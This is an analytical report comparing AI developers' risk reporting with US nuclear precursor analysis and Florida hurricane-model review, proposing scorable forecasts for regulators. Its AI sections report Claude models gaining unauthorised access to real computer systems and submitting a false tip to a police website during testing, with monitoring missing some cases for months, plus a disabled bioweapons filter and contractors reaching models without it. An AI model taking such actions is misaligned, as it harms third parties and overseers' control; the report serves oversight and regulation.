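| Engineered misalignment | Hardly | Discovery of a deliberate attempt |

The terms near the top produce results because they concern things that have already happened. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents on 30 July in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and the UK AI Security Institute had reported another from its own testing on 4 August. On the day it published the report, Anthropic could therefore have put a probability on this statement:

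> Between 15 August 2026 and 14 February 2027, Anthropic or an outside body will disclose at least one new case in which a Claude model, during testing or internal use, took an unauthorised action on a third party's real website or computer system.

The answer would have come within four weeks, when Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) disclosed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) would also have settled it, since it described unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Under the logarithmic rule, a developer that had given the statement a 5 per cent chance would have received a penalty of 3.0, compared with 0.2 for one that had said 80 per cent.

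A second forecast would test mitigation, the term that matters most to a regulator:

> In each such case, Anthropic's own monitoring will have flagged the action within seven days.

The January break-in fails this test by months, because Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A developer that had stated a 90 per cent chance of prompt detection would have received a penalty of 2.3 for this case, against 0.7 for one that had stated 50 per cent. The incident disclosed in October was probably also detected too late. According to Fortune and The Business Times, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, though part of that delay may have been in the reporting.

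The same disclosures fit Anthropic's ratings of the other two terms in the "known" row. Misalignment was certainly present, and Anthropic called the impact of the actions in the October account minimal. So the evidence counts mainly against the rating for speed of detection, and a single rating for the whole risk would have hidden this.

Both forecasts would need tighter wording before a regulator could rely on them. They would have to cover all of Anthropic's models, since the two in the main argument don't include Opus 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. They would also have to specify how severe a case must be to count. In September, Anthropic wrote that a wide search had found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins, and a month later it disclosed many milder ones, which doesn't contradict the earlier statement.

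The bigger difficulty is that the developer does the searching. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. This is one of the few places where Anthropic has disclosed counts of both harmful events and opportunities for them. But the search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged in the first.

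As with near misses, an outsider would have to do the search or set its scope in advance. The regulator would also need a count of the cases that monitoring caught promptly. Developers have less reason to announce those, so without the count, the cases that monitoring missed would look more typical than they are.

### METR's reviews

METR examined two parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

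Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

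A product can be small for different reasons, and the reason affects what happens next. Suppose two invented developers each arrive at a risk of one in 1,000:

| | Present | Harm if present | Not mitigated | Risk now | Risk if harm rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-aligned model | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Weak model | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The first developer's risk can at most double, because the harm term can't exceed 1. The second developer's risk rises tenfold when a more capable model arrives. Jurkovic and colleagues interpret Anthropic's position as closer to the second row. A regulator that looked only at the total would conclude that METR and Anthropic agree, although they disagree about how long the risk will stay low.

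METR had much more access when it examined the report's section on automated research. Anthropic's threshold for this danger is progress at twice the rate before AI assistance. In August the company wrote that its research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests no longer helped because the models had reached the top of the scale.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal data and found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.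 It agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but said they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

Here an outsider corrected an intermediate quantity within three months, long before any catastrophe could have tested the final estimate. The correction is less clear-cut than a scored forecast because METR's figure is for October and Anthropic's statement was about July, so some of the difference may be real change. METR's figure is also an expert estimate rather than a count of events, and METR reports that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

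Readers can't easily check the correction either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A regulator could see the redacted evidence in confidence, and would have needed it to check the correction, because the public evidence was not what had persuaded METR.

### A filter that was switched off

Anthropic itself found a plainer error in the report's section on weapons. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the company's classifiers, which are filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where about 133 million exchanges took place.

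The Next Web traces the gap to a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so there was no record from which to count the safeguard's failures. Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in its February report.

Testing the classifiers more thoroughly wouldn't have exposed this. A filter fails if it misses a request or if it never sees one:

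safeguard failure probability = share not covered + share covered × miss rate

Suppose a filter misses one in 100 of the dangerous requests it checks, and engineers believe it checks all of them. If 5 per cent actually arrive where the filter isn't running, about 6 in 100 get through. A filter with a tenth of the miss rate would still let through about 5 in 100. Test results support only the miss rate, so a developer that used them for the whole probability of failure could, in good faith, understate its risk sixfold.

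Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on the platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the safety-test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public.

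That is reassuring about the harm but not about the safeguard. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps it didn't know about, and it raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Coverage is a good quantity to forecast and score because measuring it doesn't require an attack. A developer could state what share of its traffic passes through a working filter, and an auditor could check this by sending harmless test messages through every route or comparing the filter's logs with usage records. A forecast of 99.9 per cent would have been wrong for eleven months, and an inspection of the platforms on any day in that period could have revealed the error.

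In another incident, a few contractors on the same platforms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this included access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip, but the route had been open for several weeks. A forecast about response times would have to specify whether to count from when the route opened or from when Anthropic learned of the breach.

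### Words and numbers

Rating these risks in words is reasonable for several reasons. No data could settle whether the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is one in 200 or one in 2,000, so a figure would be falsely precise. People who would never agree on a figure may also agree on a category, which matters when a company has to publish one document. According to the Mythos 5 review, senior people at Anthropic argued for and against raising the misalignment rating. Lawyers may prefer words too, though Anthropic doesn't give that as a reason.

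*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) partly supports each side. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a separate incident at OpenAI, thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove, which is the main complaint against stating risk in words. But she considers the science too young for structured claims that an auditor could check off a list, so she wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence instead. On this view, attaching a probability to Claim 3 today would make the claim more precise but no better founded.

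Cotra's objection is strongest for the terms that nobody can observe. It is weaker for incidents, detection times and coverage, where the evidence she wants would also settle a forecast. Asking for the forecast first, rather than for evidence alone, prevents the developer from deciding afterwards that it had expected the result.

Numbers would also let readers do the report's arithmetic. If "low" can mean anything from one in ten to one in 1,000, the product of two "low" terms can be anything from one in 100 to one in a million. Readers who agree with every rating in the table could therefore disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the "known" row.

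Numbers also make it easier to account for doubt about the argument itself. Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, though it kept the argument for "very low". Suppose that argument implies a risk of one in 10,000 but has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that the risk is one in 100 if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the argument is wrong. With figures like these, a reader could see how much the summer's incidents had reduced the company's confidence. The published change shows only the direction, as does the correction to February's rating for weapons.

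Even a numerical forecast can change meaning if the developer redefines the event it refers to. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. It now applies to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic accepts that its models may give such people significant help, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. A forecast made in February that no model would meet the threshold by August might have been false under the old wording and true under the new.

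Anthropic could keep its verbal ratings and still allow some scoring if it published the probability range each word covers and kept its definitions unchanged until the next report. Claim 3 would still be impossible to score.

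## Nuclear power: the regulator supplies the conditional probability

Anthropic chose both the structure of its risk estimate and the ratings that went into it. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, operators report what went wrong, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its own risk models to work out how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. Operators can dispute the NRC's result.

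### How the precursor programme works

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme starts from the reports that operators must file when certain things go wrong. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 reports in 2024. Screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24 closely and identified nine as precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a fault that no operator's report had covered.

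For a detailed analysis, the analyst takes the NRC's model of that plant, a large set of event trees and fault trees, and changes it to match the event. The analyst sets the failure probability to one for equipment that failed, and generally leaves it unchanged for equipment that worked or wasn't needed, because that equipment might have failed on another day. The model then gives the probability that the event would have led to core damage.

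The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) distinguishes two calculations. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst calculates the chance of core damage given that disturbance. If equipment was broken while the plant ran normally, the analyst calculates how much the fault added to the risk while it lasted:

added probability = (core-damage rate with the fault − normal rate) × duration of the fault

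A fault that raises the rate from 1 to 3 in 100,000 per year and lasts six months adds 1 in 100,000. Analysts often have to infer the duration. If a diesel generator fails its monthly test, they may conclude that it had been out of order since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, they treat the plant as having had neither generator on those days.

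An event is a precursor if its calculated probability is at least one in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page classes a precursor as important from one in 10,000 and significant from one in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. For disturbances, some plants have a higher threshold, equal to the model's figure for permanently losing the main feedwater or the condenser. Analysts excluded a March 2024 transformer fire at the Waterford plant because its probability was six in a million and Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million. A loss of power at South Texas that July counted as a precursor, although its probability was only four in a million.

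| Year | Plant | What happened | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled emergency cooling | 0.4 |
| 1977 | Davis-Besse | A relief valve stuck open | 0.001 |
| 1978 | Rancho Seco | Instruments lost power, and the operators were slow to restore cooling | 0.3 |
| 2002 | Davis-Besse | Corrosion weakened the reactor vessel's head | 0.006 |
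| 2024 | South Texas 1 | The plant lost outside power and shut down | 0.000004 |

### Davis-Besse, 2002

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's head, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. Nothing had burst, so the analysts used the formula for a fault. They combined several conditions at the plant. The cracked nozzles and corroded head made a sudden loss of coolant more likely. Debris could have clogged the sump from which pumps recirculate spilled coolant, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating it.

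The NRC's published result is 0.006, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 3 per cent chance that the head would give way during the year, multiplied by a one in five chance that cooling would then fail, gives 0.006. Because the head held, nobody could check either factor against what happened. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a reactor would take 120 years to accumulate as much risk.

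Davis-Besse is the most recent event on the NRC's list of significant precursors, which has only four entries since 1990. In its report to Congress for fiscal year 2025, the NRC found no event at a nuclear power plant serious enough to include.

### How independent the models are

An operator gets 30 days to comment on the NRC's analysis of a precursor at its plant. The operator may know about a pump or procedure the analyst overlooked, so its comments can improve the estimate. But the analyst decides what to do with them, and a second analyst and a manager review the work.

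The NRC's models are not fully independent of the industry's. *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* (Dennis, Campbell and Helton, 2018) explains that the success criteria in the NRC's models, such as how many pumps must work and how soon operators must act to save the core, come largely from the industry's models. Most of the NRC's models also leave out internal fires and floods, so analysts have to consult the operating company's figures or older studies for those.

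Reviewing events helps keep the models complete. The analyst compares each event with the model and adds whatever is missing, such as a shared cause of failure or a way for the crew to recover. A mild event can therefore reveal a pathway that the model's builders forgot. An AI developer's list of pathways gets no such test if the developer alone decides which incidents to compare with it.

### The dispute of 1982

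The programme grew out of doubts about the 1975 study. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group recommended using the study's methods, with peer review, to analyse precursors as they occurred.

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier, in the 1977 event that the NRC now rates at one in 1,000. The NRC's inquiry into the accident called on the industry and the regulator to evaluate operating experience systematically, and the NRC set up the precursor programme.

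Minarick and Kukielka published the first precursor study in 1982. They used events from 1969 to 1979 to estimate that severe core damage occurred 1.7 to 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years. The 1975 study's figure for meltdowns was equivalent to 0.05 per 1,000, so the new estimate was 34 to 90 times higher. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had founded after Three Mile Island, reviewed the events and argued that the 1982 estimate was more than ten times too high.

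The accident record was inconclusive. American reactors had run for roughly 430 reactor-years with one core-damage accident, a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.06 to 13 per 1,000, and its lower end is only slightly above the 1975 figure.

Both sides considered the same events but disagreed about the conditional probability that, after each event, the remaining equipment and the operators would have failed too. The Browns Ferry fire shows how much the estimate depends on this probability. The fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems, and the crew cooled the reactor with pumps meant for other purposes. If that improvisation had a 40 per cent chance of failing, as the NRC's current list implies, the fire alone adds 0.9 per 1,000 reactor-years to the estimate, compared with 0.09 if the chance was 4 per cent.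 Rancho Seco adds another 0.7 at its listed probability of 0.3. At their listed values, the two events together contribute 1.6 per 1,000 reactor-years, nearly as much as the study's entire lower estimate.

A regulator that scored only the number of precursors would have given both sides full marks.

### Adding up the probabilities

Statisticians raised a different objection, that adding up the probabilities for all precursors to estimate the core-damage rate can count the same potential accident more than once.

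Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years. Its diesel generators are out of order 2 per cent of the time and its steam-driven pump 5 per cent of the time, independently. The core is damaged only if the power fails while both are out of order, so the true rate is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001 per year. An analyst who treated every loss of power and every broken machine as a precursor would expect these totals:

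| Type of precursor | Expected contribution per year |
|---|---|
| Losses of outside power | 0.000100 |
| Periods with the generators out of order | 0.000098 |
| Periods with the pump out of order | 0.000095 |
| Total | 0.000293 |

The total is nearly three times the true rate because the analyst has approached one accident from three directions.

One reply is to count each route to an accident only once. In the example, adding up only the losses of power gives the right answer if the model's failure rates for the generators and the pump are correct. The NRC applies a similar rule within a single event. When a reactor trips while equipment is broken, NRC analysts may calculate both the conditional probability and the added probability, but they record only the higher one.

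Another reply is that the total can be useful even if it isn't a core-damage rate. The NRC publishes it as an index and looks for trends. If double counting triples the index every year, a doubling of the risk still doubles the index. This holds only if the degree of double counting stays roughly constant. The threshold for precursors has the opposite effect to double counting, lowering the total by excluding many small contributions.

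The index also depends heavily on a few judgements. According to Hunter, two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. If the model's probabilities for those two events were twice as high as they should be, correcting them would lower the total by about a third without changing the number of precursors.

### Operators' figures and operating data

Some of the figures in nuclear operators' own risk assessments can be compared with decades of records. *Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, an NRC study covering 1987 to 1995, found that the disturbances that can start an accident had been several times less frequent than operators assumed in their assessments. A likely reason operators overstated this part of the risk is that they used older data, while plants were getting better at avoiding shutdowns.

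The NRC's *PRA Quality for MSPI*, a draft report by NRC and industry experts, notes that the values of equipment parameters were also not a significant concern in the NRC's trial of a new performance index at 20 reactors.

At some reactors, if the high-pressure pumps fail, operators must lower the pressure by hand so that other pumps can inject water. The draft report found that plants' estimates of the chance that operators would fail to do this varied almost a hundredfold. It attributed the spread to differences between methods of assessing human reliability, and described the choice of method as partly subjective. Plants test pumps regularly but almost never have to lower the pressure by hand in an emergency, so the estimates varied most where plants had the least experience to check them against.

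### Scoring failures with the operator's weights

The new index weighted equipment failures, which anyone could count, using the operator's own risk model. It is therefore the closest nuclear equivalent to scoring a developer's precursors while letting the developer state the remaining links.

The Mitigating Systems Performance Index covers systems that stop a disturbance from becoming an accident, such as emergency power and cooling. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* describes it as an approximation of how much changes in a system's reliability and availability have changed the core-damage rate. In simplified form,

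index = sum over components of weight × (observed failure probability − normal failure probability)

The weight is how much higher the yearly core-damage rate would be if the component were certain to fail than if it were certain to work. It depends on how often the plant needs the component and how likely everything else is to fail when the plant needs it.

Suppose a plant needs a pump once in ten years, and the plant's other safeguards would then fail one time in 1,000. The pump's weight is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. If the pump normally fails in 1 per cent of starts but has failed in three of its last 100, the index is 0.0001 × (0.03 − 0.01), or two in a million. That exceeds one in a million, the limit above which the plant's rating changes from green to white and the NRC pays closer attention.

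Now suppose the operator adds the plant's fire pumps to its model as another backup, with a one in five chance of failing. The weight falls to 0.00002. Even with every failure reported, three failures now give an index of 0.4 in a million, and the pump would have to fail seven times before the rating changed.

The fire pumps may really work as a backup, so a low weight isn't proof of bad faith. But *Recommendations of the MSPI PRA Quality Task Group* (Parry, 2004) reports that the NRC worried about modelling that "artificially lowers" a system's importance. The regulator adopted or considered several protections.

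The simplest was a backstop, a failure limit that changes the rating whatever the weight. With a backstop of five failures, the lower weight would allow the operator in the example two extra failures instead of four. The backstop doesn't require anyone to decide whether the operator's model is right.

Operators also had to resolve serious criticisms from peer reviews of their models or show that the criticisms did not affect the index. The task group told reviewers to look for initiating-event rates less than a third of the usual values. The failure counts were also checked. Idaho National Laboratory's *Independent Review of Mitigating System Performance Indicator Reporting in the EPIX Database* describes a check on whether reported equipment failures were correctly classed as counting towards the index or not.

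The NRC could also compare operators' weights with one another and with those from its own models. *Mitigating Systems Performance Index Plant Comparison Database* (Mrowca and Dube, 2005) describes a database of weights from all 103 reactors then covered, with 85 per cent of the records for major components matched to the NRC's figures. Mrowca and Dube grouped similar plants and sorted the weights within each group into quartiles. A pump, for example, became a leading candidate for review if its weight was in the highest quartile in the NRC's model and the lowest in the operator's.

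This ranking finds operators that are out of line with their peers, but it would miss a bias they all shared. If every operator halved its weights, the ranks would stay the same. The actual values give some reassurance about such a bias, because Mrowca and Dube found good overlap between the two sets of weights for most components, though with substantial differences in places. Some of that agreement may come from industry assumptions that the NRC's models had adopted.

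### Fewer inspections

The precursor programme is still running, and the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June. However, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) reports that the NRC plans to "right-size" its research programme, whose office runs the precursor work, and to use related work by the Department of Energy's laboratories.

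The NRC has also used precursor counts to justify less inspection. In February 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed changes that, together with some already approved, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 per cent. Part of the argument was that the yearly number of precursors had fallen by about 60 per cent in 25 years, unplanned shutdowns had roughly halved, and serious inspection findings had become rarer. In March, the commissioners approved the proposal with some changes and asked for an assessment of the cumulative effects (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They noted that the NRC could adjust inspections again if safety declined significantly.

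The long-run fall in precursors is large, and King's case doesn't rest on it alone. But Hunter found no significant trend in precursors over the latest decade, and 16 precursors in the latest three years involved failed emergency diesel generators, equalling the record for any three-year period. The count also depends partly on what inspectors find, as the unreported fault in 2024 shows. If fewer inspection hours mean that the NRC misses more faults, the count could fall again without any reactor becoming safer.

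The performance index may be abolished. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, recommended this in April (Benney, 2026, *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*). The NRC acknowledged the recommendation, and its *Public Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July still listed the status of industry papers for discussion.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

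The most useful feature for AI is that the regulator supplies the conditional probability. If the regulator supplied the safeguard failure probability in the payoff model, the developer could lower its reported risk only by misreporting the precursor, and the regulator can score those reports. Bank regulators fix some parameters in banks' risk models for similar reasons.

Touzet and colleagues outline a different division of labour for AI, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with set limits. That would be cheaper for the regulator, and developers know their systems best. But the auditors would start from the developer's figure and have to show that it was wrong, whereas under the NRC's arrangement the operator has to persuade the regulator to change the regulator's own figure.

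An AI regulator would need a separate model for each developer, as the NRC has for each plant. If it used one failure probability for the whole industry, a developer with excellent safeguards would get no credit for them. The regulator could start from the developers' own models, as the NRC partly did, and replace the doubtful parts over time.

Mandatory reports of mild events, thresholds set in advance and a backstop based on simple counts would also carry over to AI. For example, a regulator could decide in advance to inspect any developer whose monitoring missed five harmful actions in one year, whatever the developer's model implied about the danger.

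American power reactors belong to two main types, so the NRC can group dozens of similar plants and look for outliers. AI lacks such a group, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and their safeguards differ. If one of five developers states a much lower failure probability than the rest, the comparison won't show whether it is understating the risk or has better safeguards.

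The NRC also has decades of data on parts that change slowly. If 100 reactors each test two diesel generators once a month, they produce 2,400 results a year, and results from earlier years remain relevant. Test results for an AI filter are quicker to collect but go out of date sooner, partly because attackers, unlike the hazards a diesel generator faces, learn from their failures.

Engineers can also work out from a reactor's design what will happen if two pumps stop. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no comparable design to work from, because most of a model's internal workings come from training. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely on expert judgement for many of its conditional probabilities. Having the regulator's experts make those judgements instead of the developer would remove a conflict of interest, but the experts could still be wrong by a factor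 of ten or more, as at least one side was in 1982.

Finally, the NRC has inspectors on site. King's proposal would keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating power reactor, where they can watch daily work and respond quickly to events. The FRONTIER Act would not require its verification organisations to station anyone at a developer's offices. A resident inspector with access to Anthropic's systems might have found the gap in its biological filters much sooner than the company did.

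## Hurricane loss models: each component must stand on its own

The NRC uses its own models of nuclear plants. Florida instead lets private companies build the models that insurers use to justify hurricane premiums, and a state panel checks each model part by part. One of the panel's rules forbids modellers to let an error in one part offset an error in another. None of the AI laws described earlier has such a rule, although an AI developer could similarly offset honestly reported precursors by overstating how well its safeguards work.

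### How Florida reviews a model

Florida's legislature created the panel, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, in 1995. Its tasks under *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* include settling conflicts between actuaries over how to project losses. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) lists twelve seats, including one for the state's Insurance Consumer Advocate and one for an actuary from a private insurer. Five seats were vacant in November 2025, including those for experts in meteorology and statistics.

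A hurricane loss model has three main components. The meteorological component simulates storms and the winds they bring to each house. The vulnerability component estimates how much of a building's value a given wind destroys, and the actuarial component applies deductibles and limits to find what the insurer pays. In simplified form,

average yearly loss = storms per year × average damage per storm × share that insurers pay

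The second and third factors are conditional on a storm having struck, like the later links in a developer's chain.

The Commission revises its standards every two years, and the current edition has 38 in six groups. A modeller must explain how its model meets each standard and fill in forms that compare its figures with historical records. A team of meteorologists, engineers, statisticians, actuaries and computer scientists then visits the company. The team inspects data, code and trade secrets, and watches the company run the model to check whether it has been recalibrated just to produce desirable results. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) describes a four-day visit to Moody's, which now owns the Risk Management Solutions (RMS) model.

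Finally, the Commission votes in public. A model must win a majority on every standard to pass, though the modeller can appeal a rejection. Moody's model passed in June 2025, according to *Moody’s releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications* (Mixides, 2025). The next round of visits runs from January to April 2027.

Insurers may not adjust an accepted model when they use it to justify their rates, and the modeller can't quietly change it either. If the version customers use differs from the accepted one by more than 1 per cent in expected losses for any ZIP Code, the Commission suspends its approval while it investigates.

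When the Commission votes that a model is accurate, it means that the model meets the standards. The Commission doesn't score the model's forecasts against later hurricane seasons.

### The independence standard

Standard A-2 requires that the meteorology, vulnerability and actuarial components each be "theoretically sound without compensation for potential bias from other components". A model fails if the modeller has made an unjustifiable adjustment to better match a particular past hurricane.

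Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm brings 110 mph winds to a town with $1 billion of insured homes and destroys 10 per cent of their value. A model that estimates the winds at only 100 mph will predict too little damage. The modeller could correct the wind estimate or raise the damage curve until 100 mph destroys 10 per cent. Either change gives the right loss of $100 million. But if the next storm brings 110 mph winds to a town with the same value of insured homes, and the model estimates the wind correctly, the raised curve might predict damage of 16 per cent and overstate the loss by $60 million.

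A comparison with insurance claims wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. The Commission requires modellers to compare actual and modelled losses for hurricanes such as Irma, Michael and Ian, but they must use their own model's winds. An error in the wind can therefore still hide an error in the damage. The comparison does have to break losses down by features such as construction type or county, which can expose errors that cancel in the total, such as overstated losses for wooden houses and understated losses for masonry ones.

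The reviewers can catch the rest by examining the components separately. They compare the model's winds with measurements from past storms. On one form, the modeller reports the average damage to a standard house at five wind speeds from 60 to 160 mph, which the reviewers can judge without knowing how often such winds blow. The modeller also has to show them any new claims data and engineering data, such as laboratory tests and inspections of damaged buildings.

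The independence standard has no numerical test of its own. The only form attached to it is a statement signed by an actuary, and reviewers must judge whether an adjustment is justifiable. A modeller with a plausible reason for raising its damage curve could probably pass. But it would still have to defend the curve with evidence about buildings, not by showing that the total came out right.

Coherence is a much weaker requirement. The developer in the payoff model could file 0.001 for its safeguards and still be coherent, but a rule like Florida's would also require separate evidence for that figure.

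"Independence" here refers to how the modeller justifies each component, not to statistical independence between the quantities. The Commission requires modellers to describe how storm parameters depend on one another. An AI regulator that borrowed the term would have to explain the distinction, or developers might take it as permission to ignore common-cause failure.

### What data reach each component

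| Component | Main evidence | How much there is |
|---|---|---|
| Storm frequency | Records of landfalls | 75 Florida hurricanes in 125 years |
| Wind at each house | Measurements during storms, maps of land cover | Readings from many places in a well-observed storm |
| Damage at a given wind speed | Insurance claims, engineering tests | Claims from many houses in each storm |
| Insurer's payment | Policy terms, claims | Nearly as much as for damage |

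The Commission's landfall counts include few of the strongest hurricanes. Of the 75 hurricanes, 43 were in categories 1 and 2 when they struck, 29 were in categories 3 and 4, and only three were in category 5. If storms arrive independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall rate is 0.47 to 0.75 a year, which is narrow enough to be useful. For category 5, the interval is from about one hurricane in 200 years to one in 14 years.

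Damage is easier to grade, because a single moderate storm tests the damage curve on every insured house in its path. These tests are not fully independent, since an error in the estimated wind affects all the houses in an area. They still provide varied evidence, because houses differ in age, roof and construction, and wind patterns differ between storms. Few places have experienced the strongest winds, so modellers extend the curve beyond most of their data, relying partly on engineering.

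Karen Clark, who developed the first hurricane catastrophe model, was less confident about the data. Her consulting firm's slides state that scientific data are limited for every component, including how structures respond to wind (Karen Clark & Company, 2009).

A past storm is also an imperfect test of a model whose builders already knew the losses. A better test would be to run the previously accepted version on storms that came later. The 2025 standards require claims from Hurricanes Helene and Milton, both in 2024, where available. A regulator could use those claims to score the predictions of a version completed before the two storms.

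### The five-year rates of 2006

In March 2006, RMS replaced the long-term average with a forecast for the next five years as its standard estimate of how often hurricanes strike. The forecast, developed with a panel of hurricane scientists, raised expected losses in Florida and along the Gulf Coast by 40 per cent, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006). In November, after consulting seven scientists, RMS reaffirmed the increase for 2007 to 2011. Claims Journal's *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (2006) gives the increase for the coast further north as 25 to 30 per cent.

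The scientific case was that Atlantic hurricanes had become more frequent since 1995, mainly because the sea surface had warmed. *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period*, written for RMS by Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat, adds that climate change was probably contributing and that temperatures might not return to their old level. RMS's two main competitors introduced similar models in the same year. One, AIR Worldwide, began with a 40 per cent increase and cut it to 16 per cent in 2007 (Insurance Journal, 2008).

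Florida's reviewers did not accept the new rates. Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007) reports that they questioned how RMS had chosen its scientists, what it had asked them, and its use of years with warm seas. They also could not verify that its way of combining expert opinion was acceptable. RMS withdrew the model in May 2007.

Consumer groups were more critical. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice called the change an "ad hoc adjustment at the end of the process". RMS replied that researchers widely agreed about the increase and expected it to last at least another ten years. Randy McKee, a National Weather Service meteorologist, also expected above-normal activity but thought five years was far too short a period for valid conclusions.

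Within weeks RMS returned with a version that used the average storm frequency since 1900, and the Commission accepted it. *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (Hays, 2007) notes that RMS still advised insurers to manage their own risk with the higher rates. Because the model was divided into components, RMS could replace the disputed storm frequencies, and nobody could defend the rejected rates by pointing to the quality of the damage curve.

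The next few seasons favored the critics' view. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reports that Clark's firm found the three companies' models had overestimated insured losses for 2006 to 2010 by as much as $53 billion. Pielke (2011) quotes the firm's finding that four of the five years had minimal losses and that the models had not "demonstrated any skill" in near-term projection. Although Clark was not a disinterested judge, since she had founded AIR and her firm later submitted its own hurricane model, the quiet seasons were a matter of record.

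Three days later, PropertyCasualty360 (2011) quoted an email in which RMS said Clark had misunderstood the model. According to RMS, it gave probabilistic estimates of the average number of landfalls per year and did not try to predict the number in a particular five-year period.

The defence has some merit. Suppose a $100 billion hurricane strikes once every 20 years on average and nothing else causes losses. A perfect model would predict an average loss of $25 billion over any five years, yet 77 per cent of five-year periods would have no loss, so the model would usually appear to have badly overestimated losses.

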